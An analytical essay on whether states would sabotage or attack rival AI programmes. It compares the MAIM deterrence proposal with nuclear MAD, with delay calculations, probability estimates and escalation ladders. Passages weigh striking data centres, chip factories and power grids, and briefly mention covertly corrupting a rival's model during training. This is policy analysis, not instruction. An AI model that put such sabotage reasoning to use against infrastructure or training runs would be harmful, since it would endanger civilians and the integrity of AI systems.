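In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Iskander Rehman lists "threshold observability" among the first differences between AI and nuclear weapons. After the Soviet test of 1949, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive particles from the air. Even then, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe the American monopoly was over until they saw further intelligence.

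Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters when somebody first deploys a superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know exactly when its rival has crossed the threshold or started a genuine recursion. People may also take time to agree that a system is superintelligent, particularly if it does not resemble human intelligence. Rehman compares DeepSeek's release with the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both showed Americans that they had misjudged a rival's progress.

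The air filters detected a bomb that already existed, so they ended Washington's uncertainty but gave it no advance warning. The absence of such a signal matters for the theory of preventive war because Bas and Coe assume that everyone would learn of a finished bomb immediately. Every quiet period in their model is therefore mildly reassuring. In the earlier illustration of that model, the observer's estimated probability that the programme was advanced reached only 36% after ten quiet periods.

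If nobody can see a finished system, the same ten periods of silence leave a 35% chance that the programme is still at its early stage, a 19% chance that it is advanced, and a 46% chance that it has already finished. Silence no longer reassures the observer, whose fear grows even if nothing happens. The observer might attack out of fear, or decide that an attack is probably too late and prepare to defend itself.

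This is the worst case for AI, because a developer that finished its system would probably want to use or sell it, which would reveal some of what the system could do. The numbers also leave out any other information the observer receives, which in practice is a great deal.

### Why AI may be easier to watch than the bomb was

Rehman contrasts AI companies with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, who worked in isolation imposed by the state. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how Los Alamos did not appear on maps and how families arrived under code names. American AI developers today file building permits, court investors and announce new models publicly. They compete for the same researchers, who take what they know with them when they change jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues list scientists' professional activities among the things states would watch.

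Released models are an unusually good source of evidence about a rival's progress. Several leading Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, so American officials can test them directly instead of relying on the developers' claims. No nuclear programme gave its rivals a working copy of its latest weapon. A released model shows what its developer could do some months earlier, but a series of releases still gives a fair idea of the developer's pace. METR's account of research at Anthropic gave outsiders a more direct estimate of one company's acceleration, even after heavy redactions.

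Leaks also give rivals information. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covering the company's computing infrastructure, its training methods and the performance of Huawei's systems. The newsletter found the transcript remarkable mainly for its specificity. Human sources can reveal a programme's purpose and capability, which satellites cannot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts spies, whistleblowers and unintentional leaks among the more practical ways to check for secret AI development.

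Poor security may make AI programmes even easier for rivals to see. According to a report that circulated in the White House in 2025, attackers could steal or secretly observe closely guarded models at even the most advanced American data centres (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Secrecy also failed at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. But Moscow needed a spy among a few thousand vetted people, and it could not copy a finished weapon over a network.

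Arnold thinks that China can observe American AI development more easily than the United States can observe China's, because security at American laboratories is lax and an open society is easier to infiltrate. Chinese companies release more of their models, but they have close ties to a government that can monitor citizens with few restrictions. The United States may therefore know a lot about the models Chinese developers have released but little about what they are holding back.

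This imbalance may reduce the danger for now. If the United States is ahead, as the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests, China has more reason to fear a rival's breakthrough, but it also seems to have the better view of its rival's work. A state that can follow a programme from inside has less need to attack on a guess. If it can steal the model weights, it may prefer to catch up that way.

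The advantage may not last. American companies have good reason to protect their models from theft, and each improvement in security would also leave a worried government in Beijing knowing less about how close those companies were to superintelligence.

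## Whether an attack would work and whether leaders would order one

A government that could follow its rival's AI programme closely would still need a way to stop it. The last two premises of the argument for attack are that an attack would work and that it would prevent more harm than it caused. Both are less likely to hold for AI than they were for most of the nuclear programmes that states have bombed. But leaders act on what they believe about an attack, and some kinds of sabotage may seem to have so few downsides that they are worth trying, even if they would probably achieve little.

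### What an attacker would have to destroy

Israel seems to have ended Syria's nuclear programme by bombing one building. An AI programme has many more potential targets. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist and lead author of *Striking First*, lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power plants, transmission lines, the models, and people ranging from researchers to investors. He thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively, and that crippling it by force would take "more than a few low-casualty pinpricks".

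An attacker that destroyed all 99 large data centres in Epoch AI's database, including any on its own territory, would leave more than half of the world's AI computing capacity intact, based on Epoch's central estimate.

The most valuable parts of an AI programme are also the easiest to save from an attack. A developer can keep copies of its model weights in several countries, and its researchers would still know how they trained the model. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq rebuilt its nuclear effort with little more than its scientists' knowledge and its government's money. An AI company that lost a data centre would still have knowledge and money, and it would also have a finished model.

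Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the main reason to think an attack could still work: compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Training a leading model takes a huge number of chips in one or a few places, so losing the largest site could stop the country's most advanced training run.

The developer could then move the work. Suppose a company has ten equal sites and uses three for training and seven to serve customers. If an attacker destroys the three training sites, the company can switch three others to training and restart from its last saved copy of the model. This delays training by some weeks and cuts the capacity for serving customers by 43%. The hospitals and businesses that use the model would bear most of the loss, even though the attacker was trying to stop the next model.

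### How much time an attack would buy

Destroying chips sets a programme back by roughly the time it takes to replace them. Suppose that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and that it keeps building at the same rate after an attack. Losing half its chips then costs it a year. But its developers also keep improving their methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Parshall assumes, the country's effective computing power grows sixfold a year and the same loss costs it less than five months. In general, if an attacker destroys a share f of the chips and effective computing power grows by a factor g each year, the delay in years is

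ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if only the number of chips matters (g = 2) | Delay if methods also improve (g = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | Under 1 month |
| 50% | 12 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 15 months |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 2.6 years |

The doubling of the chip stock is an invented figure, and the calculation is crude in other ways. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a large loss would also slow their research and lengthen the delay. But a government at war might shorten it by taking chips from ordinary businesses or paying for much faster construction. Even so, the table suggests that raids on a few sites would cause a delay of weeks or months. Delaney counts Chinese attacks as effective only if they delay American AI by at least six months, which on these assumptions would require destroying 29% to 59% of American AI chips.

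A single attack would also probably not be enough. If each attack delays a rival by five months, holding it back for five years would mean destroying half of its chips about a dozen times, which would be a long war. The United States and Israel went back to war with Iran eight months after their first campaign, and Iran is much weaker than either of the leading AI powers.

Chip factories are a more concentrated target, since one company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Destroying its factories would stop the stock of chips from growing but leave existing chips in place. In the example, effective computing power would then grow threefold a year through better methods alone, so the programme would continue at about 61% of its former pace. Because the factories take years to build, the effect would last much longer than that of a raid on a data centre. It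 would also harm every country that uses TSMC's chips in its phones, cars and hospitals, including the attacker's allies.

Electricity is another shared resource. Without it a data centre stops, but the chips survive and can start again once the supply returns. Disruption from an attack on the wider grid would last longer and do more harm to people who have nothing to do with AI.

The United States could also protect itself, Delaney suggests, by continuing its work in hardened underground data centres or spreading its training over many sites. A large data centre would be much harder to bury than the enrichment plant at Fordow, because it uses far more electricity and has to release all of it as heat. Delaney expects such protection to take a lot of time, effort and money, which might let China catch up. In that case the threat alone would have achieved part of the purpose of an attack.

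Sabotage could undermine trust in a model instead of damaging hardware. Delaney suggests that China might secretly corrupt an American model during training, or just say that it had. The United States might then be afraid to use the model in its armed forces, which would make a decisive strategic advantage harder to get. A false claim would be easy to make, but American developers would soon learn to discount such claims if they kept testing their models and finding nothing. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing despite Stuxnet, which is a discouraging precedent for saboteurs.

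To show how an attack could cause a delay of years, Delaney considers nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would damage the power grid and electronics across the country. An attacker that chose this would be using nuclear weapons against a nuclear power to avoid being dominated by it later. Attacks that are likely to achieve more also come closer to the war they were supposed to make unnecessary.

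### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Commercial data centres are therefore no longer safe from military attack, even if their customers are civilians or they are in countries that merely host an American company's buildings.

The attack is much weaker evidence about whether a state would start a war over AI. Iran was already fighting, and there is no sign that it meant to delay anybody's progress towards AGI. In this respect the raid resembles the bombing of reactors during the Iran–Iraq War. Mueller anticipated such cases in 2025, noting that if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney likewise thinks that attacks on AI infrastructure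 in the United States would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun. A great power may therefore be most likely to bomb its rival's data centres during a war that started for other reasons.

### Why a weak attack can still tempt a government

Mueller argues that defences that make an attack less likely to succeed discourage it only if trying is expensive, as conventional warfare nearly always is. Some ways of attacking AI would take a very small investment, so a government might try them even with only a slim chance of success.

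The earlier condition for attack, p × q × H > C, shows why a cautious government might order a covert operation that would probably fail but reject a missile campaign that would probably work. If the harm H is 100 and the chance p that it arrives is 10%, a covert operation with a 5% chance q of preventing it is worth 0.5. A government that put the cost C at 0.2, including the risk of exposure, would go ahead. A missile campaign with a 60% chance of success is worth 6. But if it carried even a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000, its expected cost would be at least 10, and the government would hold back. The numbers are invented, but the covert operation ranks above the missile campaign for a wide range of values.

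Mueller sorts preventive actions by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously, but the source of a computer intrusion might stay unknown for months. A government that expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. The attacks that are easiest to hide usually do less damage, which limits their appeal. They can also start a small clash that grows into a large war, a risk the simple sum leaves out. Mueller advises governments not to take secret preventive action against a serious adversary unless they are confident it is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences if it is discovered.

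### What the RAND study of preventive attack found

Burdette and Demelash examined the decision to attack from a political rather than a technical point of view. They asked what rapid progress towards AGI would mean for international stability, without judging whether that progress would continue. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework:

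- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The first covers the size of the harm and how soon it would arrive, and the next two cover the premises that an attack would work and would be worth the consequences. The fourth is easy to overlook. Britain and France would also fall behind if the United States developed AGI alone, but they have little reason to attack because neither expects to fight the United States or submit to its threats. Fuhrmann and Kreps found a similar pattern in nuclear cases, where a history of violent conflict made a state more likely to attack or seriously consider it.

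By this account, leaders face the most pressure to attack when they expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first state's lead to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that fall behind have time to catch up and the risk of an attack declines. Burdette and Demelash do not rule out that leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack if they thought AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and that force could prevent this without a general war.

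The working paper's two main conclusions, that the probability of war is low and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, remain in the version RAND later published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The RAND version changes the comparison from the likelihood of preventive wars to that of preventive attacks, which can include actions well short of war. The low probability still refers to war, so it gives little reassurance about quiet sabotage.

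A monopolist would plausibly be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly. The monopolist has a definite advantage to lose, and it knows from experience that AGI works and how valuable it is, whereas the other state has to act on a forecast. The monopolist may also be able to use its AGI to make an attack more effective or to limit retaliation.

The nuclear record supports this finding when the rival is much weaker but counts against it when the rival is a great power. Israel, which most governments believe has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, attacked Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 to remain the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. The United States had a worldwide monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it, though it expected the monopoly to last longer.

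If Burdette and Demelash are right, the United States is more likely than China to attack. It would do so after its own project had succeeded, to keep China from catching up. Much of the debate over MAIM instead concerns a Chinese attack on an American project that is about to succeed.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic result. It models the contest between the United States and China as a mathematical game and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when they play only once. In a single game, neither side has to fear revenge or the loss of future cooperation. Root then adds dangers that both countries would share and that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Real governments meet again after each act of sabotage, so the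 single game better describes a leader who believes that the race is about to end for good.

### Delaney's estimate of the odds

Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage, but suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot compete any other way.

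Delaney gives about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose its position as a great power, or see its ruling party fall, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. China has capable spies and should become more aware of AI's implications, but its establishment may still find talk of a decisive advantage too futuristic to take seriously. If China does expect this, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that it will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months. The logic of attacking seems strong, but an attack would break radically with how states now behave, and China might prefer to follow closely behind or steal the model. If China does act this strongly, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

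Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate that MAIM will in fact slow AI development by six months or more. The same figures imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not act effectively | 28% |
| China acts effectively and the United States backs down | 25% |
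| China acts effectively and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The last row deserves more attention than the headline figure because it gives the outcome in which war is most likely. If Delaney's numbers are right, there is about a one-in-six chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States refuses to give way. Even then, war might not follow, since the United States might just carry on in better-protected sites.

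The figures are one researcher's judgement, and Delaney admits that the claims affect one another. China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects China to act. The 42% chance of effective Chinese action looks far higher than the low probability in Burdette and Demelash's RAND study, but it includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, while theirs is for war. It still seems high for a six-month delay, because an attacker would probably have to disable much of the American chip stock.

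### What officials in Beijing and Washington believe

Mueller argues that for deterrence, the pace of progress towards AGI and its consequences matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. Leaders could attack to stop an AGI that would never have given anyone a decisive advantage, or fail to attack when it would have. He adds that competition over AI would cause a war only if leaders became more interested in using force and deterrence then failed. Most writing on the subject is about the motive, but many hostile governments have a motive for war and they rarely fight one another.

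Whether leaders go to war depends as much on what they believe about the alternative as on what they believe about the war. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders began a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the status quo was worse. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might feel the same way if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Leaders in that position could order an attack even if they knew it would probably fail.

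There is limited evidence that Chinese leaders see AI this way. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be. Delaney reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can be scaled up to superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly describes Chinese experts who saw the contest as gradual. Mueller thinks China may be content to let Americans reach AGI first because it expects to use the technology better than they do. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

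These are mostly outsiders' readings of Chinese behaviour, and they describe researchers and officials in general more than the few people who would order an attack. Scepticism could also make China's reaction more abrupt, because a government that had dismissed superintelligence for years and then changed its mind would have less time to find a peaceful response.

American opinion is easier to observe but not settled. The senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed were deeply uncertain about the technology. RAND has studied how people might act on their beliefs about AI by running exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads participants in discussing an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one exercise, Two Moonshots, players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive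 response. This fits Mueller's view that belief drives the decision, although people take risks in an exercise that they might not take in office.

Some former officials want the government to start planning for an attack. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and wrote the CNAS paper, wants it to consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has developed one. In early September 2026 he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

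A think tank's proposal is not government policy, and governments can plan an attack without deciding to carry it out. Kennedy's government looked at ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities in 1963, and a year later Johnson's decided to leave them alone. The most visible recent step on AI by the United States and China was diplomatic. When President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If each leader had expected the other to gain a decisive advantage within months, they would probably have treated the subject with more urgency.

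### Could the nuclear comparison itself raise the risk?

If leaders' beliefs matter so much, telling them that AI resembles the atomic bomb may make an attack more likely. Clark describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, which could frighten a government into striking, or they can say little and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. Clark, whose company is among those building powerful AI, expects the risk of conflict to depend largely on whether leaders come to believe in AGI.

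A small change in belief can be enough to make a state attack. In the earlier illustration, state A attacked once the risk of a hidden shift in power rose above about 14% per period. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance per period that its rival will finish an advanced AI, and a 40% chance that such an AI would be decisive. The risk of a shift is then 12%, so A waits. If a persuasive essay raises A's second estimate from 40% to 50%, the risk becomes 15% and A attacks, although the rival's programme has not changed.

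Mueller therefore advises a country leading the race not to oversell the military and coercive potential of AGI to an insecure rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also traces the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to get AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Weisiger thinks preventive conflict should be unlikely if policymakers accept that AGI will not make decisive victories easy. According to a publication from Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, talk of an "AI race" makes cooperation look like a concession.

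The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons may also be wrong, in which case leaders would be running this risk for nothing. According to Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, when the internet and other technologies that do not destroy things directly were new, people compared them to nuclear weapons, and scholars found those comparisons misleading.

Advocates of MAIM can reasonably reply that one lesson of the nuclear comparison is that a bid for dominance can end in disaster for everyone, and a government that learns this may decide not to race. Delaney accordingly suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American dash for superintelligence should try to make China more worried about such a race. That is close to the opposite of Mueller's advice, although Delaney does not take a side and lists other measures, such as reassuring China, for people who prefer the American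 dash. MAIM relies on a threat credible enough to slow the leader down, while Mueller wants the rival to feel no need to make one. Which approach is safer depends on whether the leading state would back down, and Delaney puts the chance that it would not at about 40%.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* recognises that uncertainty also has mixed effects. Not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk when they don't know how large or how near the danger is. An honest account of AI would leave much of that uncertainty in place. It would also make clear how short a delay a raid on data centres might achieve, which the phrase "like nuclear weapons" does not convey.

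Silence from governments and scholars would probably not keep leaders calm. Mueller points out that the US government has fairly little influence on opinion about AGI compared with companies and individuals who have strong reasons to talk up its power, because doing so attracts investment. Officials in Beijing can read those claims too.

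## Nuclear retaliation and threatened AI sabotage compared

Leaders who believe that AI could bring lasting dominance will think about how to keep a rival from getting it, whether or not anyone encourages them. Advocates of MAIM hope to turn that impulse into stable deterrence. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it is completed.

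### The reasoning behind MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence if it thinks the rival will either dominate everyone or lose control of its AI. The rival can foresee this, so it should conclude that it would probably lose its project if it rushed to build superintelligence. As long as each state can see and damage the others' projects, all of them have reason to hold back.

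They call an attack on a rival's AI project a "maiming attack" and arrange the options on an escalation ladder:

1. espionage, to find out what the rival is building
2. covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders quietly spoiling a training run
3. open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

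In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis gives two reasons for climbing such a ladder step by step. The target gets a chance to back down, and an attacker that doubts whether milder methods will work can try them before turning to harsher ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. Their argument combines a forecast that states will behave this way whatever anyone recommends with a proposal to make that behaviour safer. Delaney points out that critics have often confused the forecast with the proposal. A person could accept the forecast and still think it unwise to build a policy on it.

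The proposal asks rivals to discuss which projects would provoke an attack and how a conflict might escalate, so that neither misreads the other. Governments would build large data centres far from cities and military bases, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also accept inspections, and the threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand them. Hendrycks and Khoja see all this as temporary, and hope MAIM can hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify more reliably.

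The strangest requirement is that states leave their AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to avoid hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation, and Delaney's list of measures for people who favour MAIM includes forgoing the highest standard of cybersecurity. A nuclear precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, for much the same reason that McNamara had advised against building them. But that treaty left both countries exposed to retaliation, which each expected to suffer only if it attacked. A government that left its data centres exposed would have to trust its rival not to attack them during ordinary commercial work.

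### Condition by condition

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made MAD effective. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. The victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM lacks the clear red line, the visible approach, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and that the other three conditions are uncertain.

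Their list helps to show where MAIM departs from MAD, though some of its items matter more than others.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response? | A nuclear attack | A project that could give a rival dominance or escape its control |
| When does the response come? | After the attack | Before the project is complete |
| Can the threatened side still respond if it waits? | Yes, with weapons that survive | Perhaps not, once the rival has superintelligence |
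| What is the penalty? | The destruction of the attacker's society | The loss or delay of the project, possibly followed by wider hostilities |
| Whom must the responding state identify? | The country that attacked | The project it wants to stop |
| Must the other side know who responded? | It will know | Not for the sabotage to work |
| Is it safe to wait? | Yes, if enough weapons will survive | Only if the project still has some way to go |

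Under MAD, enemies may own nuclear weapons but must not launch them. MAIM would restrict what a state builds, so its red line is closer to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney concede that the line against building nuclear weapons is also fairly clear, at least for countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers.

Most of the other differences follow from whether a state loses its response by waiting. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose a government receives a warning that its rival has begun an intelligence recursion. Sabotage would cost the government 10, including the rival's reaction, and a completed recursion would cost it 100. In a month it will know whether the warning was true, and sabotage will still work if the recursion has not finished by then. Let w be the chance that the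 warning is true, and m the chance that a real recursion would finish within the month. Acting now costs 10. Waiting has an expected cost of

w × [100m + 10(1 − m)].

If the warning has a 30% chance of being true, the government should wait unless m is above about 26%. At 50% the limit drops to 11%, and at 90% to about 1%. A government that was fairly sure of the danger would therefore have to act almost immediately, even if it had only a small chance of losing its opportunity.

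A secure second strike keeps m close to zero. Submarines at sea can retaliate an hour or a week after an attack, so a government can check a doubtful warning before it does anything irreversible. In September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. If he had been wrong, the Soviet Union would still have had submarines to retaliate with.

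MAD also created pressure to act quickly, because missiles in fixed silos are easier to destroy than submarines, and both superpowers worried about having to launch them or lose them. But they could reduce that pressure by putting more weapons at sea. A similar remedy is harder to find under MAIM, because sabotage is useless once the rival has finished building its AI.

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace rested on the futility of striking first, whereas MAIM would make the threat of striking first a standing policy. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the structures differ. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say the case for MAIM rests on the features of AI. They also complain that critics hold MAIM to assumptions that MAD did not fully meet.

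Advocates of MAIM can reasonably ask critics to judge it on its own terms, but then they cannot use the long nuclear peace as evidence that it would be stable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That parallel is closer but much less reassuring, since a larger war followed the first attacks.

### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published a critique for RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, about a week after the proposal appeared. As Mazarr later summarised it, the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war.

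Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading AI projects are easy to damage and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. This answers part of the objection, since an attacker would not need to hit hundreds of targets to interrupt one important training run. But the developer could soon resume from a saved copy, so a threat to delay a project is much more believable than a threat to stop it for good.

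A government must also be willing to carry out its threat, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target could deter it from doing so. In 2018 the first Trump administration's review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that wanted to sabotage an American data centre would have to consider that risk, and might prefer American dominance to nuclear war. Missiles would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney's review, China seems unable to fire long-range missiles at the United States that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear, so they could mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear attack.

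Hendrycks and Khoja reply that attitudes will change. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and argue that once officials understand superintelligence, they may regard a unilateral attempt to build it as something close to an act of war. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a state that makes such threats is defending itself against the coercion of a state seeking total dominance.

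Attitudes may well change, but the target's attitude matters as much as the attacker's. If China came to see AI projects as a threat to its survival, the United States might come to see them as vital to its own, and defend them more fiercely. Even a justified attack can provoke nuclear retaliation. The possibility that attitudes will change therefore makes the lower steps of the ladder more believable, particularly since spies and hackers already target foreign technology, but it does not make missile strikes between nuclear powers more believable.

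Delaney suggests that a state could show it was serious by escalating gradually. The United States might dismiss a Chinese statement as one more "final warning", but repeated sabotage would be harder to ignore. But this takes time, so it works best when a recursion is slow. If a recursion took only a few months, the threatened state might have to skip the early steps, and its rival would have little chance to understand the warning and back down.

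### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" between two states that both believed in it. Neither could tell exactly when the other's project had become dangerous, so each would watch the other with near paranoia and could mistake an ordinary change in a training programme for the start of a bid for dominance.

Mazarr adds that MAIM gives the leading state a reason to hurry. If it reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks, it may be able to prevent the attack and so make the policy ineffective. A nuclear power in the Cold War had no comparable goal to race towards, because building more missiles did not remove the other side's submarines.

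Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but they argue that these dangers come from the AI race. Without MAIM, states would still fear each other's projects and be tempted to attack them. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder and regular talks would bring some order to an already dangerous contest. They would give the same answer to the objection in AI Frontiers that rivals cannot observe each other well enough.

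MAIM's proponents are right that abandoning the doctrine would not end the fear, but they also need to show that the race is safer with it than without it. That depends on how likely states are to attack if nobody plans for attacks. If attacks are almost inevitable, rules for them could save lives. If they are unlikely, as the RAND study of preventive war concluded, a public doctrine of sabotage could make them more likely by making them seem normal. Mazarr suggested that the United States and China should instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

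The reply is strongest for MAIM with inspections. In the calculation above, better information would let a government wait when a warning was probably false, and earlier detection would reduce the chance of losing its opportunity to act. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty but that the more stable forms include verification. The hair-trigger objection is hard to answer for the simplest forms, which states could also adopt most quickly.

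Abecassis doubts that states could get from the simple version to the stable one. A state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, but without inspections it may not know which projects are dangerous. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, but its rival would probably regard that as blackmail. Spying could partly solve the problem, though it would probably help China more than the United States, which seems to know less about its rival's unreleased work.

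### Unclear red lines and useful ambiguity

Abecassis also objects that nobody can draw the red line in the right place. MAIM's advocates would draw it at an intelligence recursion, but very little time may remain by then. An earlier line would have to cover much ordinary work, because a model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Even its developers cannot predict how good it will be at a particular task. MAIM's advocates want to stop only dangerous projects, but an earlier line would apply to safe ones too.

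Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion involving a huge fleet of AI systems would be a clear enough trigger. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear force after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Courts likewise enforce rules that require people to behave "reasonably". Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly which intrusions would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft or drone, but the risk probably makes it more cautious.

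These examples refute the claim that a vague red line can never deter. Abecassis's own essay includes another, the American policy of leaving unclear whether the United States would defend Taiwan. The harder problem is that AI companies could cross a vague line through their everyday work. A government has to deliberately decide to attack a power grid or invade an island, and it can easily refrain. But a laboratory may approach a recursion by giving its AI a little more of the research each month, with good commercial reasons at every step.

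The legal comparison has a similar weakness. An independent court decides whether a driver was careless, and does so after the accident. Under MAIM, the rival would judge what was reasonable and could attack before any harm occurred. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuous talks for this reason, and accept that "AGI" is too loose a term to serve as a threshold. They suggest that if talks fail, minor acts of sabotage could show that a state has crossed a line.

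The American threat over cyberattacks also supports the argument that AI sabotage could be deterred. If fear of nuclear retaliation has helped to protect the power grid from hackers, it might protect a data centre too. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the threat to show that ambiguity deters, while Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American position to show why China might not dare to sabotage an AI project. Both arguments are plausible, so ambiguity may protect such a project as well as restrain it.

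### Is losing the project enough of a penalty?

A credible threat will still fail if the punishment is too mild. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses roughly as much by giving up its AI project as by suffering a successful maiming attack, since it ends up without the project either way. It might as well pursue the project. Abecassis similarly argues that the prospect of a delay will not deter leaders who think superintelligence could bring permanent security and its absence could bring subjugation.

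Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which persuades an adversary that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAD relies almost entirely on punishment. Most of the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder work by denial, and only wider hostilities would add much punishment.

Deterrence by denial requires very reliable sabotage when the prize is large. Suppose success is worth 100 to a state, the project costs 5, and failure brings no other loss. Trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 95% chance of stopping the project. If failure also led to wider hostilities, with a loss of 100 to the state, a chance of about 48% would be enough to deter it. A harsher punishment makes up for unreliable sabotage, but it also increases the danger of the general war that MAIM is meant to prevent.

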